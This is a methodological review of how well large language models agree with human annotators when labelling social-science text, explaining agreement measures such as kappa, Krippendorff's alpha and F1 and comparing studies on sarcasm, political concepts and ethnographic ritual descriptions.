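# Agreement between Language Models and Human Annotators: Whether Model Size or Training Data Predicts It

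## How language models label text and how agreement is measured

Text annotation means assigning labels from a fixed set to text, following written instructions. Researchers in politics, psychology and communication rely on it to turn speeches, news articles and social media posts into data they can count and compare. For decades, trained assistants or paid workers on online platforms did the labelling. Software could do part of the work, but only after learning from many examples that people had labelled. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can label text from the instructions alone, and since 2023 researchers have used them for more and more of this work.

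Given the same texts and instructions, one model's labels may match a human coder's about as often as a second human's would, while another model's match far less often. Size may explain the difference, with bigger models matching people better. Training data may matter more, since training shapes how a model interprets labels such as "populist" or "sarcastic", and that interpretation may differ from the researcher's. Testing either explanation requires a measure of agreement, and the common measures are easy to misread.

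### From codebook to label

Labeling starts with a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for deciding which label fits each text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) illustrates the whole procedure with one codebook, which is used to score how specific a student's study goal is from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names Friday's tutorial and all five assigned articles scores 2.

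The researcher copies the codebook into the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and puts the text to be labeled in the user prompt. A short script sends both prompts to the model and stores the reply, then repeats this for each remaining text, thousands of times if needed.

On receiving a prompt, the model computes which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next. Fang and colleagues liken this to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a handful of measured variables. A language model uses thousands of variables and computes them from the input itself. Call that list of numbers h. Every token i in the vocabulary has a matching list of learned weights wᵢ, and its probability is

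P(token i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the prompt ends with a request to classify the goal as specific or vague, most of the probability should fall on those two words, and the one that comes out is the label. It is the likeliest continuation, which need not be the right answer. A setting named temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice: at 0 the most probable token nearly always wins, and higher values let others through.

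Researchers still have to convert the model's reply into a category. A model may answer "two" or "this conversation scores a 2", or write a page of discussion with the score at the bottom. Researchers can write code to extract the number, or use structured output, which restricts the reply to a format fixed in advance. Here, that format is a whole number from 0 to 2 and, optionally, a few sentences of reasoning.

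Even so, the model may not apply the concept as the researcher defined it. In a trial on ten conversations, the model's score matched the expert's on three and was one point too high on the other seven. Its written reasons described one goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", which suggests that it was also grading two qualities that were not in the codebook.

The learned weights in the formula are among a model's parameters, and model size means the number of parameters, usually given in billions. The model in that trial, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has eight billion. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning, the "Instruct" in the model's name, then trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, often with the help of human ratings, so that it follows a codebook rather than continuing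 its text. Some models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before giving a label.

How hard a text is to label depends a good deal on whether it states the answer. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* (Herderich, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with medical records. If a record notes that a skin condition "developed because of a streptococcal infection", the cause is overt, and someone without medical training can find it. If the record only lists symptoms, the diagnosis is latent, meaning that a reader has to infer it, and perhaps only a doctor can. Sarcasm, framing and political leaning are also latent. Careful people often disagree about them, so any test of a model on latent content has to allow for disagreement among humans.

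### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of texts to which two coders gave the same label. When a researcher treats one of the coders as correct, the same figure is called accuracy. Percent agreement does not account for agreement by chance. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree on about half of them, and two who answer "no" to almost every question will agree on nearly all of them, even if neither has read the texts. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that agreement gets harder as the number of categories grows, so 80% agreement is harder to reach with fourteen categories than with two.

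Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. If pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ the share one would expect by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa bases pₑ on how often each coder separately used each label. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize it because this can make kappa higher when the coders' disagreements all run in one direction. Suppose two coders agree on 40 yes and 40 no out of 100 texts and disagree on the remaining 20. If the disagreements run equally in both directions, kappa is 0.60. If one coder chose "yes" in all 20, kappa rises slightly, to 0.62, although a one-sided habit is arguably the worse fault in a coder.

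Krippendorff's alpha avoids this by pooling the labels of all coders before working out what chance would produce. Its general form, as given by Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed within texts. Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the same labels had landed on the texts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Values below 0 mean that coders disagree more than chance would have them do. For two coders and a yes-or-no label the formula reduces to

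α = 1 − (n − 1) · o / (n₀ · n₁)

where n is the total number of labels (two per text), o is the number of texts on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ count the "no" and "yes" labels. Krippendorff works a case in which two coders match on six items out of ten. With 14 zeros and 6 ones among their 20 labels, alpha is only 0.095.

Alpha also copes with any number of coders, with gaps in the data and with ordered scales, where a near miss should cost less than a wild one. The ten conversations about study goals show what the last point is worth. Fang and colleagues treated the scores as points on a numerical scale and got an alpha of 0.22. Treat 0, 1 and 2 as unrelated categories and the same labels give −0.14, because every one-point miss then counts as a complete one. (After several rounds of rewriting the prompt they reached 0.89.)

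Computer scientists more often report the F1 score, which requires deciding whose labels count as correct. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that are right; recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and it drops sharply if either one is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the categories, giving a rare category as much weight as a common one.

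### Why the same 90% can mean two things

Suppose two coders label 100 texts in each of two tasks. They differ on 10 texts each time, and each coder says "yes" to five of those 10. About half the texts deserve a "yes" in the first task, but very few do in the second.

| | Balanced label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both coders say no | 45 | 85 |
| Coders differ | 10 | 10 |
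| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

To calculate alpha, both tasks use n = 200 and o = 10. In the balanced task, each label occurs 100 times, so α = 1 − (199 × 10)/(100 × 100) = 0.80. The task with the rare label has 180 "no" labels and 20 "yes" labels, so α = 1 − (199 × 10)/(180 × 20) = 0.45.

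The lower figure gives a researcher who cares about the rare category reason to worry, because the two coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 texts that at least one of them labelled "yes" in the rare-label task. But the number of disagreements is the same in both tasks, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.45 comes from how common the label is. Alphas from tasks with different base rates (the share of texts that deserve each label) therefore can't be ranked directly. A model that scores 0.45 at spotting a rare theme and 0.80 at sorting texts into two equal piles may be making errors at the same rate in both. Comparing several models on one set of texts is much safer, since the base rate is the same for all of them.

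Real data show the same pattern as the example. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently hand-labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them agreed 88% of the time on whether a text was about fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. They agreed slightly more often, 90% of the time, on commercial issues, a much rarer label, yet alpha was only 0.37. They also warn that a single label can change alpha a lot in samples this small. Changing one disputed text to an agreed "yes" in the example above raises alpha from 0.45 to 0.52 in the rare-label column, but by only about 0.02 in the balanced column.

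Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to require an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80, according to his 2004 textbook as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*. Many researchers treat these values as cutoffs. Of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded, one exceeded 0.80 and two more exceeded 0.67, though the coders had skipped the training and practice rounds that a normal project would include. Alpha is also only an estimate. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated 40 news articles with an alpha of 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the judgments and estimated a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81, with about a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80.

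Not everyone accepts alpha as the standard. Herderich and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and others in which percent agreement tracked true reliability far better (a correlation of 0.84) than alpha and related coefficients did (0.31). Those coefficients mostly reflected how lopsided the labels were. On Herderich and colleagues' own hate-speech labels, from four coders and 997 tweets, raw agreement was 73%, alpha was 0.50, and Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.67. Reporting raw agreement and the base rate alongside alpha takes one extra line and lets readers see how much of a low alpha is due to one label being rare.

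### Reliability, consistency and validity

All of these coefficients compare two sets of labels. What a high value proves depends on where the sets came from.

Agreement between two sets of labels is evidence of reliability if different coders produced them independently from the same codebook. It suggests that someone else could follow the instructions and get much the same data. If one coder produced both sets on two occasions, agreement shows only consistency. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks consistency, which he calls stability, as the weaker evidence because a coder can keep repeating the same mistake. He also warns that coders who settle their doubts by discussing them will produce inflated agreement figures, since the agreement then rests partly on unrecorded conversations.

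A much-quoted early paper, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), reported "intercoder agreement" of 97% for ChatGPT at a low temperature and 91% at the default one, against 79% for trained assistants and 56% for crowd workers. The human figures compare labels from two different people, but the ChatGPT figures compare two runs of the same model. The ChatGPT figures therefore measure consistency, on which a program that labeled every tweet "relevant" would have scored 100%.

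Validity is separate from reliability and concerns whether a label captures the concept the researcher has in mind. Improving one can reduce the other. Nakamura and colleagues point out that if researchers define a concept as the presence of a keyword, any two coders will agree perfectly, but the keyword may be a poor stand-in for the concept. Coders who use their judgment come closer to the concept but agree less. Labels that appear valid can still lead to incorrect findings, because errors that lean in one direction can distort a regression even when accuracy is high.

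### What the labels are scored against

A model's score also depends on its reference labels, the set that counts as correct.

Experts are the usual choice for labeling latent content, but a score against their labels shows only how closely a model matches their reading, and experts do make mistakes. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, could check for mistakes because he asked coders to guess the party of the American politician who wrote each tweet, and the politician's real party is on record. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields were right 83% of the time on average. For a tweet marking Down Syndrome Awareness Month, two of the three experts and eight of ten crowd workers guessed Democrat, while OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered Republican. If the experts' majority label had been the reference,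 GPT-4's answer would have been counted as an error. Most concepts in social science have no public record to check against, so errors of this kind in the reference labels usually stay hidden.

Crowd workers cost less, but their labels vary more. Pooling their answers helps. In Törnberg's study, the average crowd worker was right 80% of the time, while the most popular answer among ten was right 85% of the time. Pooling may not be enough for harder concepts. Herderich and colleagues first tried crowd workers for their study of replies to online hate, got alphas of 0.2 or lower, and switched to a team of four psychologists. A model that disagrees with labels that noisy may well be the better coder. Researchers also can't be sure that paid workers now label the texts themselves instead of pasting them into a chatbot. If workers use a chatbot, the agreement score compares one model with another.

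With adjudicated pairs, two people label every text independently, and a third person or a discussion settles disagreements. This removes careless errors, and a score against the resulting labels is a fair test of whether a model follows the codebook as its makers finally understood it. When a text is truly ambiguous, the adjudicator's choice is still only one of several defensible readings. Some researchers drop the disputed texts instead. Gilardi and colleagues computed accuracy only on texts where both trained coders had agreed, which gives cleaner reference labels but probably a higher score, since it excludes the hardest texts. Nakamura and colleagues give some idea of the effect by comparing models with one human at a time. In the tasks with better human reliability, the models matched that person on 89% of texts where the other two humans agreed and 66% where they didn't.

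The newest kind of reference uses labels produced by models. Either several models label each text and the majority answer becomes the standard, or one strong model drafts labels for people to check. Fang and colleagues list the second method as a way to save time, preferably with a different model from the one being tested. Without the human check, a high score shows that a model resembles other models. These models have learned from much of the same text and may share its errors, which their agreement would not reveal. Disagreement within a panel of models is more informative because it tends to occur on texts that people also disagree about.

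Agreement can also be measured without a single correct answer. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) computes alpha for a group of human coders, then replaces each person in turn with the model and computes it again, repeating the process on hundreds of resampled sets of texts. If alpha hardly changes, the model behaves like another member of the group. In this kind of test, a small p-value supports equivalence. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on a dataset from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The method suits tasks where people legitimately differ, but if the human coders are poor, a model can pass without labelling well.

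### The first studies

The wave of research on language models as annotators began in March 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. Across 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Törnberg's preprint *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) followed a month later. In the published version, GPT-4 identified the party behind 93% of 500 American tweets, against 86% for the most common answer among the three experts. These results persuaded many researchers that the approach worked, but they could not show why, because each study tested only one language model of this kind. GPT-4's success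 might have come from its size, the political text in its training data, its instruction tuning or an easy task, and without other models for comparison, these explanations fit equally well. Comparing the two studies doesn't help either, because they used different texts, labels and standards of correctness.

Gilardi and colleagues suggested that later work compare different models. In 2024, *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* reran their tasks on an extended set of 9,777 texts with GPT-4 and two models that anyone can download, LLaMA and FLAN. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, compared a wider range of open models with ChatGPT and with conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples. These comparisons can show which model did best on a given task, but they give weaker evidence of why, because models from different developers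 differ in size, training data and tuning at once. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher needs a model family, meaning models from one developer and generation that share most of their training data and method and differ mainly in the number of parameters.

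## How much agreement depends on the task

A model can match people closely on one label and do barely better than chance on another. A researcher needs to know how much the task alone can change a model's score before attributing that score to the model's size or training. On sarcasm, for example, one study found that neither people nor models could rate it reliably, while another found that some cheap models recognised it almost every time.

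### Four kinds of latent content

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, had 33 people and seven language models rate the same 100 sentences. The researchers wrote or adapted 25 sentences each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm, and every rater used a scale from 1 to 5. The people came from 18 European countries, were mostly academics, and did the task at a research meeting in Salamanca in June 2024.

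The seven models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. An eighth variant used GPT-4o with a longer prompt, in which it played two raters and a judge who picked the final score. Each variant rated the sentences on three consecutive days in August 2024. Bojić and colleagues report 19,200 model ratings, although eight variants rating 100 sentences on three days would produce 2,400. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the scores matter less now than the pattern across the four tasks.

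| | Sentiment | Political leaning | Emotional intensity | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Alpha among models | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Mean rating, people | 3.19 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| Mean rating, models | 3.22 | 2.79 | 3.19 | 3.89 |
| Standard deviation, people | 1.60 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Standard deviation, models | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.37 | 0.82 |

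The alphas among models measure only how closely the models agreed with one another. The models agreed more than the people did about political leaning, but they could all have misread the same sentences. To compare models with people, Bojić and colleagues tested whether the two groups' average ratings differed. The difference was significant only for emotional intensity, which the models rated about a quarter of a point lower, though GPT-4's average (3.43) was almost the same as the people's.

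Equal averages are weak evidence of agreement. Two raters who each give half the sentences a 1 and half a 5 will both average 3, even if they disagree about every sentence. The study therefore shows how the task changes agreement within each group, but not how often a model and a person gave the same sentence the same rating.

The stability of the models' ratings over the three days also varied by task. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in a model's ratings that comes from real differences between sentences rather than from the model rating the same sentence differently each time. It was at least 0.99 for every model on sentiment and at least 0.96 on emotional intensity. Ratings of political leaning were just as stable for every model except Gemini, which scored −0.41. On sarcasm, the values ranged from 0.84 for GPT-3.5 down to 0.30 for GPT-4 and −0.07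 for Gemini.

Alpha is low for sarcasm partly because of how it is calculated. It drops when everyone uses the same part of the scale, for the same reason that it drops with a rare yes-or-no label. Raters gave most of the sarcasm sentences similar scores. Llama's scores averaged 4.11 with a standard deviation of only 0.31, so it must have answered 4 almost every time.

The table allows a rough correction. If the ratings are treated as evenly spaced numbers, then

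variance within a sentence ≈ (1 − α) × (standard deviation)²

For the human annotators, the square root of this is about 0.4 points for sentiment, 0.9 for emotional intensity, 1.0 for political leaning and 0.9 for sarcasm. By this estimate, they differed by about as many points on sarcasm as on political leaning, although alpha was less than half as high for sarcasm.

The sentences themselves were also hard to judge. For example, Bojić and colleagues placed "You've really outdone yourself this time" at the sarcastic end of the scale, but a manager might say it sarcastically to a colleague who has just wrecked a project or sincerely to one who has just saved it. Raters were told to rely on the text alone, which doesn't show which meaning is intended.

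### Sarcasm in texts written to be clear

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tests models on sarcasm that a careful reader should be able to recognise. Its benchmark, ContentBench, has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. Each is a sarcastic critique, a genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, instructed to make them easy for a human reader but hard for a model that relies on keywords. One post warmly congratulates a classroom trial on raising test scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models labelled it sarcastic, and the rest labelled it genuine praise.

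GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 set the reference labels. Each model labelled every post, and Haman kept a post only if all three gave the same answer. He then checked all 1,000 himself. Requiring agreement removed the ambiguous posts, but there were few of them. In the half of the benchmark that is balanced across the five categories, the three models agreed on 500 of 518 candidates. The posts were probably clear mostly because of the instructions for writing them.

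Because of this design, ContentBench measures whether a cheap model interprets clear text the same way as three strong models, not whether it agrees with human coders. Two of the three labelling models also wrote the posts, so the benchmark may favour the signals of sarcasm that those two models tend to use.

On the balanced half, the average model found 52% of the sarcastic posts and between 93% and 96% of the posts in each of the other categories. A quarter of the models found 14% or fewer of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter found more than 92%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the first studies of ChatGPT as an annotator, scored 79.6% on the balanced half, close to the 80% that a model would score if it missed every sarcastic post and labeled all the others correctly.

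The other half of the benchmark consists of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified when Haman was selecting them. The ten best cheap models each identified at least 96% of these, and their overall scores on the 1,000 posts ranged from 97% to nearly 100%. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, identified 4% of the sarcastic posts.

So a low score on sarcasm can come from either the model or the text. On the ContentBench posts it comes from the model, because the posts contain clues that better models pick up. On the Salamanca sentences, the 33 mostly academic raters also failed to agree, so even a better model would have had no settled answer to match. The two studies can't show how much each cause contributes in an ordinary research project, because no panel of people labelled the ContentBench posts and ContentBench's strongest models never rated the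 Salamanca sentences.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate the division. Once the reference labels are fixed, two new people label a sample using the model's instructions. Suppose the people depart from the reference on a share H of the texts and the model departs from it on a share M. The part of the model's error attributed to the task is then

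M × H / (H + M)

and the rest belongs to the model. If both are wrong on 20% of texts, the formula assigns 10 percentage points to the task and 10 to the model. Xu and colleagues apply it to ordered scales and calculate it separately for near misses of one step and for larger errors.

The formula is easy to apply, but it depends only on how often people and models make errors, so its result is the same whether they mislabel the same texts or completely different ones. If unclear texts cause the errors, people and models should mislabel the same texts. Checking this requires several people and several models to label each text.

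### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues have the most thorough data of this kind. They labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies themselves and gave the same texts to 13 models. Seven were open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, the oldest being Mistral 7B from May 2024. The other six were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Every task was a yes-or-no question about one concept, and people and models used the same codebook.

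The three human coders' agreement with one another varied enormously:

| Concept | Texts | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Campaign messages from a laboratory election | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate policy | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | Summaries of European Parliament legislation | 0.64 | 86% |
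| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | UN speeches | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | Gun-lobby editorials and newspaper letters | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | Village assemblies in India | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with retired US diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.36 | 75% |
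| An adversary's domestic politics | US documents from Cold War crises | 0.27 | 64% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

Taxes and fiscal policy, which texts usually mention outright, rank near the top for agreement, and emotive rhetoric, which readers have to infer, ranks last. But the difference between stated and implied content explains only part of the order, since gun control, which sounds like a simple topic, ranked below moral rhetoric. Agreement also seems to depend on how often texts contain borderline cases that the codebook doesn't settle. For instance, members of parliament constantly thank and praise one another, but the codebook for emotive rhetoric had no rule for routine courtesies, and coders did no better than chance on that task.

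Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups of seven, at an alpha of 0.4. On the more reliable tasks, the three people's agreement with one another averaged 0.61. Twelve of the 13 models averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the people, and only Mistral 7B scored lower. On the less reliable tasks, the people's average fell to 0.28, and the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A typical model's alpha was about 0.2 higher on the more reliable tasks than on the less reliable ones, a difference slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the twelve.

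That comparison somewhat overstates the task's effect, because rare labels lower alpha. Three of the seven less reliable tasks had fewer than 14% positive labels, but the coders still agreed on at least 85% of the texts in those tasks. Comparing raw agreement on individual texts avoids this problem.

### The texts that divide people

Models matched one person's label less often on texts where the other two people disagreed. Agreement fell from 89% to 66% on the more reliable tasks and from 81% to 65% on the less reliable ones.

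When two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, the third person's label decides the majority. The contested figures therefore show that the models agreed with the majority on about two thirds of the texts that split the humans two to one. That is better than guessing, so some of these texts did lean one way, but it is much lower than the agreement on clear texts.

Models were also more divided among themselves on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity,

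Gini = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models answering "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks it averaged 0.075 where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they weren't. For comparison, one dissenter among 13 models gives 0.14 and two give 0.26. The less reliable tasks showed almost the same jump, from 0.085 to 0.239. The main difference between the groups was in how many texts split the people: 135 of 700 in the more reliable group and 260 of 700 in the other.

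It is hard to tell in advance which texts annotators will disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues tried to predict disagreement from a text's length, rare words, hedges, negations, unclear pronouns and typing errors. Only length had a statistically clear effect, and only for the human annotators. A speech warning that rising seas threaten the survival of the Maldives is easy to read, but it is hard to decide whether a threat to a country's existence counts as a "security" threat.

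If coders disagree because the boundaries between categories are unclear, defining those boundaries better should reduce the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the Cold War documents, where three coders had to decide whether a passage was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. One of the coders wrote a more detailed codebook with clearer definitions, guidance for mixed cases and worked examples. When all three coded the same 100 texts again, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved as well, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders.

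Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both have about seven billion parameters, got worse with the clearer codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to apply longer instructions consistently. The clearer codebook therefore widened the gap between models, even though human annotators agreed with each other more when they used it. A comparison of model sizes could come out differently depending on which version of the codebook the researcher used.

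The rise in human agreement may overstate the benefit of the new rules, since the coders had seen the texts before and one of them had written the rules. Crowd workers who were new to the material provide a better check. Nakamura and colleagues randomly gave ten of them the old codebook and twelve the new one, for the same 20 texts. Alpha was 0.05 among workers using the old codebook and 0.36 among those using the new one. Agreement with the three authors was 60% and 66%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few texts. The clearer rules evidently made the workers more consistent with one another, but it's less certain that they brought the workers closer to the authors' reading. All of this evidence comes from a single task.

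### How strong is the claim of equivalence?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that their labels alone give little reason to prefer either. The pattern across texts supports this conclusion, but the human side of the comparison is weaker.

The three coders, political science PhD students at Harvard, also wrote the paper. They knew what they were testing and had prepared the codebooks. They skipped training and discussion on purpose, because talking to each other would have given them information the models lacked, but they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Matching three coders who hadn't trained together at 0.61 doesn't show that a model would match a trained team at 0.80.

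Averaging over seven tasks partly offsets the imprecision of 100-text samples, but a model score of 0.47 is still well below the human score of 0.61. "Comparable" is a fair description of the models as a group but is generous for the weakest ones.

Most of the original studies hadn't published their codebooks, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models being tested, draft new ones from the articles, then corrected the drafts by hand. The prompt limited the definition and each rule to ten words. Rules that short leave many borderline cases undecided, which would lower agreement for both people and models and make it easier for a model to look as good as a person.

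Nakamura and colleagues checked this by repeating the exercise on three datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers:

- On sentences from British party manifestos, the six original coders had averaged an alpha of 0.45 with one another. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.44 with them.
- On nostalgia in European manifestos, the four original coders averaged 0.56. GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 and Gemma 3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.57.
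- On political violence in Pakistan, with twelve categories, GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 against the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The three authors managed only 0.46.

These results make it unlikely that short codebooks produced the whole finding, at least for strong models. Weaker models didn't reliably reach the human level.

Coders may also disagree because they are inexperienced rather than because the texts are unclear. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) describe what seems to be such a case in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*. They had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether the speaker was expressing a feeling, judging someone's behaviour or appraising a thing. Even after practising in class for a semester, the students didn't reach high agreement. The models came closest to a trained linguist, and reached an F1 of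 0.77 after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). In a project like this, a researcher would be wrong to take the students' disagreement as a sign that the texts were unclear.

Nakamura and colleagues partly rule this out. They recruited five political scientists who work on the relevant subjects, two for climate security and three for fiscal policy, and gave each 20 texts. On the ten texts per task where the models agreed most, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time. On the ten where the models were most divided, the specialists agreed 60% of the time, the same as the three PhD students, so expertise didn't make those texts any clearer. But the test covered only 40 texts and two subjects, neither of which needs the kind of specialist training that the linguistics task did.

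The equivalence also doesn't extend to crowd workers. Each of the 165 workers labelled 20 texts, half chosen because the models agreed on them and half because they didn't. Across the 14 tasks, the workers averaged an alpha of 0.20 with the three authors, while the models averaged 0.33 on the same texts and agreed with the authors more than the workers did on 11 tasks. The workers found the same texts difficult, but they also disagreed fairly often about texts that everyone else found easy, which suggests carelessness or confusion as well as ambiguity.

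### Rituals that people could code and models could not

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and asked about 121 features, such as whether a ritual marked a death or how emotionally arousing it was. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to DeepSeek V3.1 with 671 billion, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

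For 115 of the features, almost all the reference labels came from one expert. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, had an average F1 of 0.41 on these, and the weakest result was 0.12. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose and on movements such as dancing, which the texts tend to state outright, but below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and other features that required inference.

With only one coder, we can't tell how many of these errors were matters of interpretation. The other six features are more informative because two people independently coded each text. These features were whether participants sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison. Cohen's kappa between the human coders ranged from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for general movement.

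Models did better on the features that people agreed on more, with a correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and model F1. Nakamura and colleagues found the same relationship, but this correlation is based on only six features. Six independent points with that correlation would give a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the result alone is weak evidence.

The models' shortfall on the easy features is more informative, because it is too large for unclear texts to explain. People agreed almost perfectly about singing, but the models averaged an F1 of only 0.57, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. Goodall and colleagues compare these F1 scores directly with kappa, a comparison that favors the models. On a yes-or-no label, kappa can never be higher than F1, so two people with a kappa of 0.92 would have an F1 of at least 0.92 if one were scored against the other.

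### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' scores are closer than their conclusions. Nakamura and colleagues call models comparable to people on their less reliable tasks because the models' alpha was between 0.29 and 0.44 and people's was only 0.28. Goodall and colleagues call a best F1 of 0.41 inadequate. Alpha and F1 aren't interchangeable, but both studies include many labels that models reproduced poorly. The studies disagree largely about how well people do on the same material.

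The human coders in the two studies also worked differently. Goodall and colleagues used expert coders who worked in pairs on hundreds of texts and settled their disagreements by discussion. If they held those discussions while they were still coding, the pairs could have developed a shared understanding that wasn't in the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately prevented their coders from doing this. The models got a one-line definition of each feature. Some of the human lead on ritual texts may therefore come from that shared understanding, and a fuller codebook might give a model part of it. Goodall and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to write detailed codebooks for 115 features.

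The choice of models explains some of the low averages. Two of the seven models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters. When one of the six coordinated actions was absent, Llama 3.2 still reported it more than 98% of the time. Perplexity Sonar, which searches the web, received only the name of the ritual, the culture and details of the source, not the description itself. But weak models can't explain all of the low averages, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B also fell short here, and they are close relatives of models that did well on the political texts.

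That leaves text length as a strong candidate. The median ritual description had 653 words and the longest nearly 9,000, while many of the political texts were a sentence or a paragraph. A long description contains more that a model can mistake for the feature in question. The odds that a model would correctly mark a feature absent fell by 42% with each increase of one standard deviation in length (on a logarithmic scale). The odds of finding a feature that was present rose slightly with length, presumably because a longer text contains more clues.

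Goodall and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in accuracy came from the model and how much from the task, and the split depended on the type of error. When a feature was present, the model, the prompt and the properties of the text together explained only about 4% of the variation in whether the model found it. Adding the properties of the feature, such as whether it had two options or several, raised that to 22%. When a feature was absent, the model and prompt alone explained 25%. Most models were therefore likely to miss a hard feature, but only particular models tended to report features that weren't there.

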